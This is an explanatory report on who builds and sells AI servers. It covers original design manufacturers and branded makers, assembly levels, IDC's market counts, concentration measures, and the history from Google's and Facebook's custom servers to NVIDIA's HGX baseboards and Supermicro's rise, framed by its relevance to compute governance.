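# Who makes AI servers: direct purchasing from original design manufacturers, market structure and compute governance

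## How an AI server is built, sold and counted

An AI server is a data center computer whose most important parts are accelerators, chips that specialize in the parallel arithmetic of AI. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company NVIDIA; Google has its own accelerator, the TPU. Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Lenovo and Supermicro sell AI servers under their own names, with support and financing. They are called original equipment manufacturers (OEMs), a confusing name because other companies often do the manufacturing. Those companies are original design manufacturers (ODMs), mostly Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn that design and build hardware for others to sell or use under their own names.

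In the 2000s, large internet companies began to buy servers directly from the ODMs instead of from the brands. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026) of IDC, in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion*, put such direct sales at $89.7 billion for the second quarter of 2026, or 53.9% of server revenue worldwide. The share was 60.6% a year earlier, so the brands have recently regained some of the market. IDC is a market research company, and the trade press closely follows its quarterly server counts.

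Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI development by tracking, allocating or restricting computing hardware. It relies on the fact that the most capable AI systems need very large numbers of chips, which somebody has to make, put into servers, sell and ship. How much a government can learn or control depends on how many companies handle the hardware at each step and what each knows about the next buyer.

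### From chip to data center

For a server with NVIDIA GPUs, NVIDIA designs the chips but owns no factory to make them. Its foundries include Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung, which make the chips on silicon wafers, according to *Business*, a chapter of NVIDIA's 2026 annual report. For packaging, the next step, NVIDIA uses CoWoS, a TSMC technique that places the processor and stacks of fast memory side by side on a shared base, so data travels only a very short distance between them. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory.

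The packaged accelerator needs a board, power, cooling and a network before it can work. Many manufacturers number these stages of assembly from 1 to 12, and three of the numbers are mentioned constantly in the server business.

L6 is a finished circuit board. A typical firm at this stage is Wistron, which NVIDIA lists with Foxconn (formally Hon Hai Precision Industry) and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble and test its products. However, *Server Manufacturing Levels*, by the Taiwanese server maker GIGABYTE, applies L6 to a "barebones" system, meaning a motherboard already in its chassis with power supply and cooling, but perhaps without processors or memory. Market analysts tend to mean the board alone. Hsiao's *Global AI server market and industry trends, 2025* refers to "L6 boards", and TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) tracks L6 as motherboard production. A company's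 share of L6 output can therefore refer to boards or to half-finished machines, depending on how the source defines L6.

L10 is a finished server. Workers at a firm such as Quanta or Wiwynn install the processors, accelerators, memory, storage and network cards, load the basic software and run the machine hard to expose weak parts. Lockwood's practical test for L10, in *manufacturing level*, is whether the server can boot into an operating system. In the newest AI systems the L10 product is often a compute tray, a flat chassis that holds processors and accelerators and slides into a rack.

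L11 is a finished, tested rack. The manufacturer adds switches, power distribution and cables, plus pipes and leak detectors if the rack is liquid-cooled, then checks the whole assembly for heat, flow and pressure. This stage used to be mostly a convenience for the customer, but it became more important once NVIDIA began to sell rack-scale systems, in which a whole rack works as one machine. NVIDIA's 2024 Blackwell design, for example, connects 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs. A rack can fail even if each tray has passed every test by itself. According to TrendForce, Foxconn leads in racks for NVIDIA chips. Some suppliers go on to L12, where they connect and test many racks as one cluster.

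These stages can take place on different continents. Wiwynn's *Supply Chain Topology* places the company's board and chassis work in Tainan, Taiwan, and Johor Bahru, Malaysia. The hardware then travels by air or sea to plants in Mexico and Czechia, or stays in Johor Bahru. At each of these locations, Wiwynn combines it with key components that suppliers ship directly, tests the racks and sends them to data centers. The expensive chips therefore need not pass through the factory that made the board.

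The operator becomes responsible for the rack at the data center. If it ordered at L11, it has little left to do, because the manufacturer's staff have already done the racking and cabling. The hardware review site ServeTheHome reports that hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers, bring up servers in bulk at under three seconds per machine, which is less time than it takes to unbox a single L10 server.

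A server with custom chips follows a similar path but involves different companies. A custom chip is an accelerator that a cloud company designs, or has a partner design, for its own use. Broadcom, for example, works with Google on such chips, and TrendForce reports that Inventec and Wiwynn concentrate on servers that use them.

Assembly is the hardest of these steps for outsiders to trace. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga trace chip design and manufacturing to a handful of companies without much trouble. They say server assembly is much harder to trace because a rack contains thousands of cheaper components and the plants are spread across Asia, the United States and countries near the data centers, such as Mexico.

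### Two routes to the buyer

A finished server reaches its operator by one of two routes. In the first, a branded maker takes the order, invoices the operator and provides support. The branded maker may have built the server itself, or an original design manufacturer (ODM) may have built it. For example, The Next Platform described HPE's Cloudline range in 2017 as Foxconn equipment that HPE sold to cloud companies under its own brand. In the second route, the ODM invoices the operator directly.

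Customers who pay a brand's margin get support, which a hospital or a bank needs because it does not keep a team of server engineers. They also get integration, the work of making hardware, firmware and software run together. That work has a large fixed cost. TechSpot's *Bending metal* describes five to ten people spending a month or two on a new server design, which with prototypes costs a few hundred thousand dollars and often more than a million. A million dollars adds $20 to the cost of each server in an order of 50,000, but $20,000 in an order of 50. A small buyer therefore does much better to choose from a catalogue and share the design costs with thousands of other customers.

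The brand may also finance the purchase, and it then bears the risk that the customer cannot pay. Dell had $132.3 billion of AI orders still to deliver at the end of October 2026, according to Libnanews' *Dell reports its forecasts, supported by IA servers*, and it told investors that it examines customers' financing and access to electricity. Both checks make sense because the seller must commit to costly components well before delivery, and a customer without power for the racks is likely to delay taking them.

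Hyperscalers have their own engineers and plenty of cash, so they can do without most of this. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 65% of the world cloud market, according to a figure that Carpinelli and colleagues quote, and Meta runs data centers on a similar scale for its own services. The other buyers include neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI computing power. Governments also buy servers for national AI programs, and ordinary enterprises buy them for their own offices and data centers. In the quarter to April 2026, NVIDIA earned almost as much data center revenue from all other buyers ($37.4 billion) as from hyperscalers ($37.9 billion).

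The same kind of buyer can get its servers by different routes. The Next Platform noted that in 2017 Microsoft was still buying many servers from Dell and HPE when price and configuration suited it. The company that first buys the chips may also not be the one that runs them. NVIDIA separates its direct customers, which include ODMs, branded makers and some cloud companies, from indirect customers that buy through them. It has exact figures for its sales to direct customers, three of which accounted for 21%, 17% and 16% of its revenue in that same quarter. It estimates sales to indirect customers from purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. In its *Segment Information* for the year to January 2026, NVIDIA estimates that 76% of its data center revenue from Taiwanese customers was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

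### What IDC counts

The same GPU can show up in the revenue of NVIDIA, an ODM and Dell, so adding up their sales would count it three times. IDC avoids this by counting the sale of the complete server, and its definitions determine which company it credits with the sale.

IDC defines a server as a multiuser computing device that accesses and delivers services over a network. It counts a server as accelerated only if the vendor sells it with an accelerator already installed. If the operator adds accelerators later, the server still counts as non-accelerated. IDC divides accelerated servers into those with GPUs and "other accelerated", which includes servers with custom chips such as Google's TPU or with FPGAs, chips that a customer can reconfigure after purchase.

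IDC bases its market shares on vendor revenue, which its *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Grew 1.5% Year Over Year* (2021) defines as the money that server vendors recognize for new systems and upgrades sold through direct and indirect channels. It includes the cabinet and cables, processors, memory, communications boards, disks and bundled software. A vendor that buys expensive chips and resells them inside a server therefore reports much more revenue than one that does the same assembly on consignment, where the customer or the chip designer owns the expensive parts.

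IDC sorts vendors by brand under two headings, OEM and ODM Direct. IDC's *Worldwide 2019 Enterprise ODM Direct Infrastructure Market Value Surpasses $21B* (2020) gives the fullest public definition of ODM Direct. The ODM must sell the system to the customer without a branded maker or other intermediary. The ODM or its integration partners must also do the final assembly and ship the product to the customer's site, although the customer may do some of the installation. Under this definition, a server that a cloud company assembled itself from purchased boards would fall outside the category. In 2019, seven manufacturers made 89% of the category's $21.2 billion in server and storage sales, and seven cloud companies, four American and three Chinese, bought about 85% of the machines.

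These are shares of revenue, which can be higher or lower than shares of machines shipped. When IDC first published ODM Direct figures, in 2013, the category had 6.5% of revenue but 14.4% of shipments, according to The Register's *Branded server vendors* (2013). The ODMs' machines sold for about $2,400 each and other vendors' for about $5,700. AI has since made the difference between revenue and unit shares much larger. GPU servers brought in $87.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026 at an average price near $170,200, which implies roughly half a million machines. Non-accelerated servers brought in $51.4 billion at about $13,000 each, or close to four million machines. GPU servers therefore made up 52.6% of revenue but at most about 12% of units.

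Neither revenue nor the number of servers sold measures computing power. Revenue from GPU servers rose 28.1% over the year to that quarter while the number of GPU servers fell 10.8%, so the average price rose 43.6%. Stolarski and colleagues report that vendors mainly blame expensive memory and the rationing of components. Some of the extra money may have bought faster chips, or more of them per server, but revenue alone doesn't show how much went to chips and how much to higher memory prices. Estimating computing power requires knowing which accelerators went into the servers and how many.

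If Wistron builds a server and Dell sells it, IDC's tables credit the revenue to Dell and omit Wistron. ODM Direct therefore shows how customers buy servers but is a poor measure of who builds them. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher that looks at the factories, credits Taiwanese companies with 80% of server shipments, well above any share that IDC has given to ODM Direct. Because DIGITIMES counts machines and IDC counts revenue, the difference is not an exact measure of the ODMs' work for brands. Still, the ODM Direct share can fall without the factories building fewer servers.

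The figures are also estimates of a secretive business. In 2017 IDC rebuilt its model and concluded that the ODMs had been selling much more to cloud companies than it had thought. According to The Next Platform, the revision added just under $1.3 billion to ODM Direct revenue for the second quarter of 2016, more than doubling it to about $2.4 billion. Changes of a point or two from one quarter to the next therefore deserve some caution.

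### Measuring concentration

Carpinelli and colleagues describe chip design, chip manufacturing and server assembly as oligopolies, markets that a few firms dominate. The usual measure of such concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in a market. If three firms hold 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the HHI is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Three equal firms would give an HHI of about 3,333, and a monopoly would give the maximum of 10,000. Because the shares are squared, one large firm raises the index far more than several small ones with the same combined share.

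That property makes IDC's public tables awkward to use, since ODM Direct appears there as a single line. Treating that line as one company would add 53.9 squared, or about 2,905 points, to the index for the second quarter of 2026. If five ODMs split those sales equally, the correct addition would be about 581. Even with every ODM's direct sales listed separately, the index would measure concentration among sellers. It would understate the manufacturing share of an ODM that filled its own direct orders and also built servers for Dell, because the Dell servers would count as Dell's sales.

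## Up to 2015: large internet companies begin buying directly from manufacturers

### Google's own servers

By the early 2000s, Google ran its search engine on custom-made servers. *Web Search for a Planet* (Barroso, Dean and Hölzle, 2003) describes clusters of more than 15,000 machines with much the same parts as a mid-range desktop PC. Google divided its index of the web into pieces and kept copies of each piece on several machines. If one machine failed, software sent the query to another with the same piece, so the site stayed up with slightly less capacity.

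Google therefore had little use for much of what server brands sold. It left out redundant power supplies and disk arrays that survive the loss of a drive, because the copies it already needed to handle traffic also protected it against failures. It chose hardware by cost per query, meaning the cost of buying, hosting, running and repairing a machine divided by its performance. By that measure, top-of-the-line processors were usually not worth their price.

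Barroso and colleagues illustrate the savings with prices from late 2002. A rack of 88 plain two-processor servers cost about $278,000, or roughly $1,600 per processor. A high-end server with eight processors of the same speed cost about $758,000, or roughly $95,000 per processor. Most of the difference paid for fast internal connections and reliability that Google didn't need. However, the $278,000 was a vendor's price, which the engineers used because Google's own machines had no market price. The example therefore shows how much a buyer could save with plain servers, but gives little indication of the further savings from skipping the vendor.

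Uniformity also made it practical for Google to do without a server vendor. Most of its servers ran one of a few programs, and with good tools 1,000 identical machines took little more time and money to maintain than 100. Repair staff could replace broken disks and power supplies in batches. Google also wrote its own software, so it did not need a supplier to make other companies' programs work on the hardware. Barroso and colleagues thought the same approach would suit any service that handles many independent requests on interchangeable servers, which covers much of what large websites do.

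Google said little about its later machines until 2009. According to Dice's *Google* (2012), it then revealed that it had been packing up to 1,160 servers into a shipping container since 2005. It had also replaced the usual central backup power system, which wastes energy, with batteries.

### Facebook publishes its designs

Facebook began similar work in 2009. According to Facebook (2011), the project started with three people and an electronics lab in the basement of its Palo Alto headquarters. Over two years the team designed servers, power supplies, racks and battery cabinets for a new data center in Prineville, Oregon. In April 2011 Facebook published the specifications and mechanical drawings and launched the Open Compute Project so that other companies could use and improve them.

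The Prineville servers had no paint, logos or front panel, and leaving out nonessential parts saved more than six pounds of material per machine. Facebook also powered the racks from a 480-volt system, which removed one transformer stage and its losses, and used server power supplies that converted the electricity to a single low voltage.

Open Rack, a later standard from the project, moves the power supplies out of the individual servers and onto a shared shelf in the rack. Two metal bars at the back of the rack carry the power, and a server connects to them as it slides in. The space for equipment is 21 inches wide instead of the usual 19, inside a cabinet of the same outer width, which leaves more room for air to flow. All cables attach at the front, so a technician can replace a server without walking behind the rack into the hot exhaust air. These changes matter a lot to a company that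 fills whole halls with racks but very little to an office with three servers, so a brand that designed for both had to compromise.

Facebook reported that its Prineville data center used 38% less energy than its existing facilities to do the same work and cost 24% less. Hansen notes in *Facebook's Open Compute Project* that the existing facilities in the energy comparison were leased, so Facebook had not designed them for its own needs. Both percentages cover the entire data center, including the building and its cooling, so they don't measure how much Facebook saved on servers or how much of that saving came from avoiding a server brand's profit margin.

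Publishing the designs also made suppliers easier to replace, since several manufacturers could now bid to build the same machine. *Why HPE No Longer Wants to Sell Cheap Servers to Cloud Giants* (Wong, 2017) describes the Open Compute Project as a way for Facebook, Google and Microsoft to make suppliers compete for large orders. In its press release for the launch, Facebook (2011) named two server brands, Dell and HP, among the companies that had helped develop the technology, and said that a Dell unit would build servers to the specification. But a brand that builds to a customer's design loses its main way of standing out and has to compete on price with the companies that manufacture its servers.

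### The manufacturers open sales units

Quanta had long built servers for the brands to sell. In The Register's *Taiwanese giant Quanta sold one out of every seven servers last year* (2013), Mike Yang, who ran Quanta's cloud business, said the company "did not go looking for this" direct business. He said operators of very large data centers were unhappy with general-purpose machines and came to Quanta for servers that fit their workloads. Quanta could name only two of these customers, Facebook and the hosting company Rackspace.

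Quanta set up Quanta Cloud Technology (QCT) in May 2012 to sell to such customers, with a US base in Fremont, California. Wistron founded Wiwynn for the same purpose that year. These units did work that a brand would otherwise have done. QCT was about to open a Seattle office for sales and technical support, and about 600 Quanta engineers near Taipei worked on server designs for customers. Quanta made the boards and base systems in Shanghai, completed assembly in Fremont for the Americas and in Greece for Europe, and trucked the finished racks to customers.

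Direct sales made up 34% of Quanta's server business in 2011 and grew 143% in 2012, The Register reported. If sales to server brands stayed flat, direct sales reached about 56% of the total in 2012. Quanta expected direct sales to double again in 2013 and its work for the brands to shrink. Its direct sales went to a few dozen customers, which is probably why it needed only a small sales operation.

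Quanta said it shipped 1.2 million server nodes in 2012. IDC counted 8.1 million servers sold worldwide that year, so Quanta built about one in seven if each node counts as one server in IDC's data. IDC's public tables did not yet show Quanta's share.

### Intel's figures and IDC's first counts

Intel could see the change better than analysts who counted finished servers, because both the server brands and the companies that designed their own machines used its processors. In September 2012 Diane Bryant, the head of Intel's data center group, told reporters that HP, Dell and IBM had accounted for 75% of the company's server-chip sales in 2008, whereas eight companies made up the same share in 2012 (Route Fifty, 2012). Google, which did not sell servers, was about fifth among the eight, according to Dice.

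Concentration among Intel's customers had clearly fallen, but the two figures aren't enough to calculate by how much. Three companies with 25% each would contribute 1,875 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and eight companies splitting the same 75% equally would contribute about 703. Equal shares give the lowest possible value in each case, so if HP and Dell were still much larger than the other six in 2012, the index fell by less than the difference suggests.

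Three companies still took most of the revenue from server sales. In IDC's figures from August 2012, HP had 29.6%, IBM 29.2% and Dell 16.0%, a total of 74.8%. A commentary in Datamation cited IDC's data to argue that reports of the three companies' demise were premature. These figures are compatible with Bryant's comparison, because IDC counted IBM's mainframes and Unix machines, which did not use Intel's server chips, and left out the servers that Google built for itself. Bryant's comparison therefore shows that some very large buyers had stopped buying from the brands, but not that the brands had lost their dominance among the customers who stayed.

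The purchasing power of server brands such as HP and Dell had become less useful to large internet companies. Google and Facebook both bought processors directly from Intel, even though outside manufacturers assembled Facebook's servers. *Secrets of Intel's "Super 7" Cloud Computing Customers* (Higginbotham, 2015) reported that by 2015 Intel had a name, the "Super 7", for seven cloud customers that got chips before anyone else. HP or Dell could hardly offer such a customer a better deal on processors than the customer could get itself.

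In December 2013, IDC began reporting direct sales as a separate category, ODM Direct. According to Blades Made Simple's *IDC Reports Worldwide Server Market Revenues Declines -3.7% Q3 2013*, IDC had previously counted complete servers from the ODMs under "Others" and had not counted partly assembled systems, often called "self-built" servers. The new category included both, and IDC revised its data back to 2008 to match. Nearly 80% of the category's revenue in the third quarter of 2013 came from the United States, and *Quarterly Server Sales Drop Nearly 4 Percent, IDC Says* (Woodie, 2013) lists Google, Amazon, Facebook and Rackspace as the main buyers.

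The table below combines the quarterly figures in IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Revenues Decline* with the annual ones in IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Revenues Increase 5.2% in the Fourth Quarter*.

| Period | ODM Direct revenue | ODM Direct share | HP/HPE | Dell | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2012 | $540 million | 4.3% | 26.6% | 16.6% | 27.9% |
| Third quarter 2013 | $783 million | 6.5% | 28.1% | 16.2% | 23.4% |
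| Full year 2014 | $3,955 million | 7.8% | 26.2% | 17.6% | 18.4% |
| Full year 2015 | $4,366 million | 7.9% | 25.6% | 17.5% | 13.0% |

On these figures, direct buying explains only a small part of the brands' lost market share. The combined share of HP, Dell and IBM fell by 15 percentage points between the third quarter of 2012 and 2015, while ODM Direct gained less than four. IBM accounted for nearly all of the loss. Its Unix servers were selling badly, and in October 2014 it transferred its business in standard x86 servers, which use Intel or compatible processors, to Lenovo.

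The early ODM Direct figures are probably too low. IDC later revised its 2016 figures sharply upward, and there is no obvious reason why the errors would have begun that year. Quanta's sales also suggest this. The Register guessed that Quanta's server revenue in 2012 was $3 billion to $4 billion. If a little over half of that was direct, Quanta alone sold about $2 billion of servers to the companies that operated them, nearly as much as IDC's third-quarter figure implies for all ODMs over a full year.

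The manufacturers' role was also larger by other measures. IDC's Taiwanese office estimated that direct shipments by Taiwanese companies made up about 20% of the world's servers in 2015, according to CENS's *Taiwan's Global Shipments of Servers & Server Motherboards in 2015 Exceed 90%*. In the narrower market for cloud equipment, which includes storage and networking, ODM Direct had 25.6% of revenue in 2015, according to IDC's *Worldwide Cloud IT Infrastructure Spend Grew 21.9% to $29.0 Billion in 2015* (2016). Its share fell from 27.8% in 2014 because other vendors' cloud sales grew faster than direct sales, which rose by 12%.

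### How the branded makers responded

IBM left the standard server business by selling its operations to Lenovo for $2.3 billion. Dell stayed, and had a unit that designed custom machines for large web companies. HP tried to sell servers like those of the original design manufacturers under its own name.

In April 2014 HP announced an agreement with Foxconn for a new line of low-cost servers for cloud companies. *HP, Foxconn to Jointly Build Servers for Clouds* (Burt, 2014) reported that Foxconn would design and build the servers, and HP would add services and sell them. HP called this a joint venture, although Circuits Assembly noted that it involved no equity. HP's resellers were enthusiastic. One told CRN (*HP, Foxconn Team To Break Price Performance Server Barrier For Internet Giants*) that no competitor would be able to match the servers on price and performance. Another could not see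 why internet companies worth billions would want to make servers.

The servers, which followed Open Compute standards, went on sale as Cloudline in March 2015. The plan's weakness was that Foxconn could sell to the same customers without HP. Hyperscalers needed little of HP's support and were large enough to demand heavy discounts if they did buy from HP. Fortune (2017) described the profits on such sales as "slim to none".

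In October 2017, HPE, which took over HP's server business when the company split in 2015, announced that it would stop selling custom-designed commodity servers to its "Tier 1" customers. Silicon UK lists these as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Apple, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Earlier that year, HPE had disclosed much lower demand from one of its largest cloud customers, reportedly Microsoft. HPE continued to offer the eight companies its more profitable equipment, such as storage systems and high-end servers, and it kept Cloudline for smaller cloud companies.

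Analysts Wong interviewed thought HPE was right to leave. Patrick Moorhead of Moor Insights & Strategy said there was no money in selling commodity servers to the largest clouds, while the next tier of providers was growing faster in percentage terms. Ashish Nadkarni of IDC pointed out that HPE would no longer compete with Foxconn for the same orders while depending on it to build servers. Dell said it had no plans to leave, but its executives did not explain how they made the business profitable.

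### What analysts expected

In 2014 branded server makers still seemed secure in most of the market. The research firm Gartner (2014) estimated that large enterprises accounted for more than 60% of it. These customers knew little about the ODMs and tended to doubt that unbranded servers could perform well enough. The ODMs also had few support staff, little experience selling through resellers, and weak ties to the companies whose software enterprises used. But Gartner thought the Open Compute Project might make some enterprises more willing to try ODMs.

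Gartner forecast that direct sales would reach 16% of x86 server shipments by 2018, worth $4.6 billion. By 2015, direct revenue had already almost reached $4.6 billion by IDC's count, and the Taiwanese estimate of shipments had passed 16%. Gartner was largely right that the customers would be a handful of cloud companies, which still bought most ODM Direct machines in 2019, but it greatly underestimated how many servers they would need.

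## 2016 to 2023: accelerators become most of a server's cost

### From the DGX-1 to a standard eight-GPU design

In 2016 the typical server was a board with one or two processors, memory and a few slots where customers could add a GPU. This suited AI training poorly, because GPUs training the same neural network constantly exchange data and ordinary slots were slow. In April 2016 NVIDIA announced the DGX-1, a complete server with eight of its new P100 GPUs. They exchanged data over NVLink, NVIDIA's own high-speed connection. TOP500's *NVIDIA Delivers DGX-1 Supercomputer in a Box to OpenAI* gives the list price as $129,000.

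NVIDIA had sold a few complete machines before, as a side business. It did so partly to reach markets that the branded makers did not necessarily serve, according to *NVIDIA Unveils the DGX-1 HPC Server* (Smith and Cutress, 2016). TOP500 described the DGX-1 as a sort of reference platform until other server makers could get the P100 more easily. Customers who wanted P100s early therefore had a good reason to buy the whole server from NVIDIA.

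GPUs already accounted for most of the price of NVIDIA's DGX servers. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) compares the price of each server with the price of eight separate GPUs. The server cost 1.54 times as much as its GPUs in the P100 generation, 1.69 times as much in the V100 generation and 1.66 times as much in the A100 generation, so the GPUs made up about 59% to 65% of the total.

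NVIDIA also wanted the ODMs that supplied hyperscalers to build around its chips. In May 2017 it started a partner program with Foxconn, Inventec, Quanta and Wistron (NVIDIA, 2017). NVIDIA gave them early access to its GPU technology and to HGX, a reference design for an eight-GPU machine, and its engineers helped them move from a customer's order to production. The DGX-1 used the same design, as did Facebook's Big Basin servers and a machine that Microsoft had developed with NVIDIA and Foxconn's subsidiary Ingrasys.

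Feldman (2017), in *NVIDIA Amps Up AI Cloud Strategy with ODM Partnerships*, called HGX an attempt to set an industry standard for GPU boxes. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared it to ATX, the standard for the size and layout of PC motherboards that lets parts from different companies fit together. The early version was fairly open, because Microsoft and its partners had published their chassis design. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Announces Partnership To Accelerate Machine Learning-Optimized Server Deployment* reported that the chassis also worked with AMD's GPUs and Intel's accelerators.

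In 2018 NVIDIA followed with HGX-2, which connected 16 GPUs through a new chip called NVSwitch. The switches connected every GPU to all the others, while in the earlier design each GPU had direct links to only some of them. Lenovo, Supermicro, Quanta's QCT and Wistron's Wiwynn announced servers based on HGX-2, and the four ODMs in the partner program were also designing systems around it.

### What the baseboard contained

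By 2023 NVIDIA sold server makers the GPU section as a finished part, the HGX baseboard, so they no longer had to build it from a reference design. *Nvidia's Ramp* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2023) describes how the version for the H100 GPU was made. NVIDIA sent the packaged chips on consignment to Foxconn, which mounted each one on a module. Wistron then put eight modules on a board with four NVSwitch chips, added cooling and tested the result. NVIDIA recorded its revenue when it sold the finished boards to server makers. Foxconn and Wistron thus worked on the boards as NVIDIA's contractors, while their own server businesses needed the same boards from NVIDIA.

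NVIDIA now decided how many GPUs the board held, how much memory each had, how they were connected and how the board delivered power to them. The server maker designed a chassis to fit the board, with enough power and cooling, and could still choose the CPUs, main memory, storage and network cards. NVIDIA's own version of the server, the DGX H100, could draw 10.2 kilowatts.

Those choices had little effect on the price. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, start from a typical quote of $270,000 for an H100 server and suggest a cheaper processor, half the main memory and no BlueField-3 cards, which take over networking work from the processor. These changes save $13,600, or about 5%. A buyer could save more by installing four fast network cards instead of eight, but this would halve the server's bandwidth to other servers, which most neocloud customers did not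 want. Server makers could compete on delivery, cooling, support and their own margin, but they all bought the most important part from NVIDIA.

### An ordinary server and an H100 server compared

*AI Server Cost Analysis* (Patel and Wong, May 2023) estimates the component costs of two kinds of server. One is an ordinary two-processor server with a terabyte of memory, at the price a large-volume buyer would pay, and the other is the DGX H100. The table takes the processor and GPU shares from *Why AI Servers Outperform Traditional Servers* (Architects' Tech Alliance), which seems to describe the same two machines but names no source, so the shares are less certain than the prices.

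| | Two-processor server | Eight-GPU H100 server |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $10,424 | About $270,000 |
| GPUs | None | 72.6%, or about $195,000 |
| Processors | 17.7%, or about $1,850 | 1.9%, or about $5,100 |
| Memory, excluding memory packaged with the GPUs | Nearly 40% | Under 5% |
| Manufacturer's margin | About $700, or 6.7% | 2% to 3%, or about $5,400 to $8,100, if an ODM builds it |

The GPU figure probably includes the switches and the rest of the baseboard, because Patel and Wong treat the board as a single item. That may explain part of the increase from about 60% in the A100 generation.

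The manufacturer's margin in the last column needs a separate estimate because NVIDIA itself sells the DGX H100. Patel and Wong put NVIDIA's gross profit on each one at almost $190,000, or about 70% of the price. That profit includes markups on both the baseboard and the complete server. *How Dell Is Beating Supermicro* (Patel, Nishball and Goh, 2024) estimates that ODMs earn a margin of about 2% to 3% on the servers they build for hyperscalers. Applying that margin to a $270,000 machine gives the range in the table.

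An ODM therefore earned roughly eight to twelve times as many dollars on an H100 server as on an ordinary one, but a much smaller share of the price. It also took on more risk because, unless the customer supplied the baseboard on consignment, the ODM had to buy that part, worth nearly $200,000, and was not paid until it had delivered the server.

All these figures are outside estimates from 2023 and 2024. Hyperscalers probably paid less than $270,000, which would also make the ODM's dollar margin smaller.

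### NVIDIA decides who gets scarce GPUs

NVIDIA could not make enough H100s in 2023. Patel, Xie and Nishball blamed limited CoWoS packaging capacity and a shortage of stacked memory. NVIDIA was buying the newest type of stacked memory from only one supplier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is the kingmaker, says analyst firm Omdia* reported that customers waited nearly 11 months for an H100 in late 2023.

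With a queue that long, NVIDIA had to choose whose orders to fill first. Server makers short of Intel processors could offer AMD's instead, but they had no comparable substitute for the H100. TweakTown's *Analyst* put NVIDIA's share of AI GPU hardware at more than 90%. It also cited an estimate by the research firm Omdia that NVIDIA's share of the cost of server components rose from 15% in the first quarter of 2023 to 44% in the fourth. Omdia called NVIDIA a "kingmaker" because server makers' growth now depended so heavily on their relationships with it. HPE said the GPU shortage had contributed to an unexpected fall in its sales, according to File Hippo's *Nvidia now plays kingmaker in the server court, says Omdia* (2024).

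NVIDIA also influenced the server market by choosing which final customers received its GPUs. It gave large GPU allocations to neoclouds, some of which it also invested in. Neoclouds mostly bought from branded makers, so a GPU that NVIDIA promised to a neocloud was more likely to end up in a Supermicro server than in one that Quanta sold directly.

Patel and Nishball report that many people in the industry believed NVIDIA gave preference to customers who also bought its networking equipment, though this belief is weak evidence that it did. NVIDIA would have had a substantial incentive to do so, since *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* puts the network between servers at about 19% of the hardware cost of a GPU cluster.

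NVIDIA's power over allocation weakened as supply improved. By May 2024 a customer could order a GPU server from either Dell or Supermicro and receive it in the third quarter. Patel, Nishball and Goh therefore rejected the common explanation that Dell was gaining customers because NVIDIA favored it.

### Supermicro's growth

Supermicro had 2.2% of world server revenue in 2016 and 2.7% in 2017, according to IDC. By the fourth quarter of 2023 it had 8.0% and had passed HPE, which had 6.8%. It sold $3.2 billion of servers in those three months, compared with $1.8 billion in all of 2017. Omdia's figures show a faster rise, from 5% to 10% during 2023.

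The main reason was that Supermicro had the right product when several larger competitors did not. AI developers such as OpenAI trained their models on servers with eight A100s, but Dell offered only a four-GPU version, for the smaller scientific computing market. Dell was also late with an eight-GPU H100 server, and Patel, Nishball and Goh say this made it NVIDIA's lowest-priority partner. They describe Supermicro as the only source for many neoclouds, enterprises and government-backed AI projects in 2023 and early 2024.

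Supermicro could move quickly partly because it builds its servers from a stock of interchangeable boards, chassis and power supplies, which it could adapt to a new baseboard. The baseboard also made a large engineering department much less of an advantage, because NVIDIA had already solved the hardest problem, connecting the GPUs.

Liquid cooling was another selling point. According to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, an ordinary server rack uses about 12 kilowatts and an air-cooled H100 rack about 40, enough for roughly four servers at full power. Liquid carries away heat much better than air, so a customer can put more servers in each rack. Air could still cool the H100 adequately, though, and liquid cooling probably won Supermicro fewer orders in 2023 than early availability did. Liquid cooling became much more important with the rack-scale systems that followed.

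Supermicro's growth also depended on when NVIDIA delivered. In August 2023, after its share price had more than quadrupled that year, Supermicro disappointed investors by forecasting flat revenue for the next quarter. Patel, Xie and Nishball thought the lag between NVIDIA's sales and Supermicro's could explain such results. In their deliberately exaggerated example, NVIDIA records the sale of a baseboard in July, but Supermicro still has to build and install the server and may not record its own sale until October.

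### Market shares at the start and end of the period

IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surges 26.4% in the Fourth Quarter* (2018) put ODM Direct at 17.5% of server revenue in the fourth quarter of 2016, a revision of the 7.9% first reported in IDC's *Worldwide server market revenue declines 4.6% in the fourth quarter* (2017). The share rose to 20.6% a year later and, according to IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Increased 91% During the Fourth Quarter of 2024* (2025), to 35.4% in the fourth quarter of 2023. Quarterly direct sales grew fivefold over the seven years, from $2.9 billion to $14.3 billion, while the rest of the market nearly doubled.

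The research firm Dell'Oro also found a large shift, estimating that unbranded server makers took more revenue in 2023 than the three largest brands combined (reported in Converge Digest, 2024).

IDC's releases for 2016 and 2017 divide servers into volume, midrange and high-end machines, so they don't show what share had accelerators. The share was probably small, since Dell'Oro Group's *NVIDIA Led Server and Storage Component Revenues in 2023* reports that accelerator revenue first exceeded processor revenue in 2023.

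IDC's later data suggest that GPU servers made up roughly a third of server revenue at the end of 2023. This estimate assumes that they made up exactly half in the fourth quarter of 2024. IDC reports that they made up more than half in 2024 as a whole, and that revenue from them grew 192.6% between the fourth quarters of 2023 and 2024. Dell'Oro's estimate for the first quarter of 2024 is higher, at over half of all server sales. However, Converge Digest's *Dell'Oro* puts the accelerated share of the branded makers' revenue at only 27%, so the new spending went disproportionately to the ODMs.

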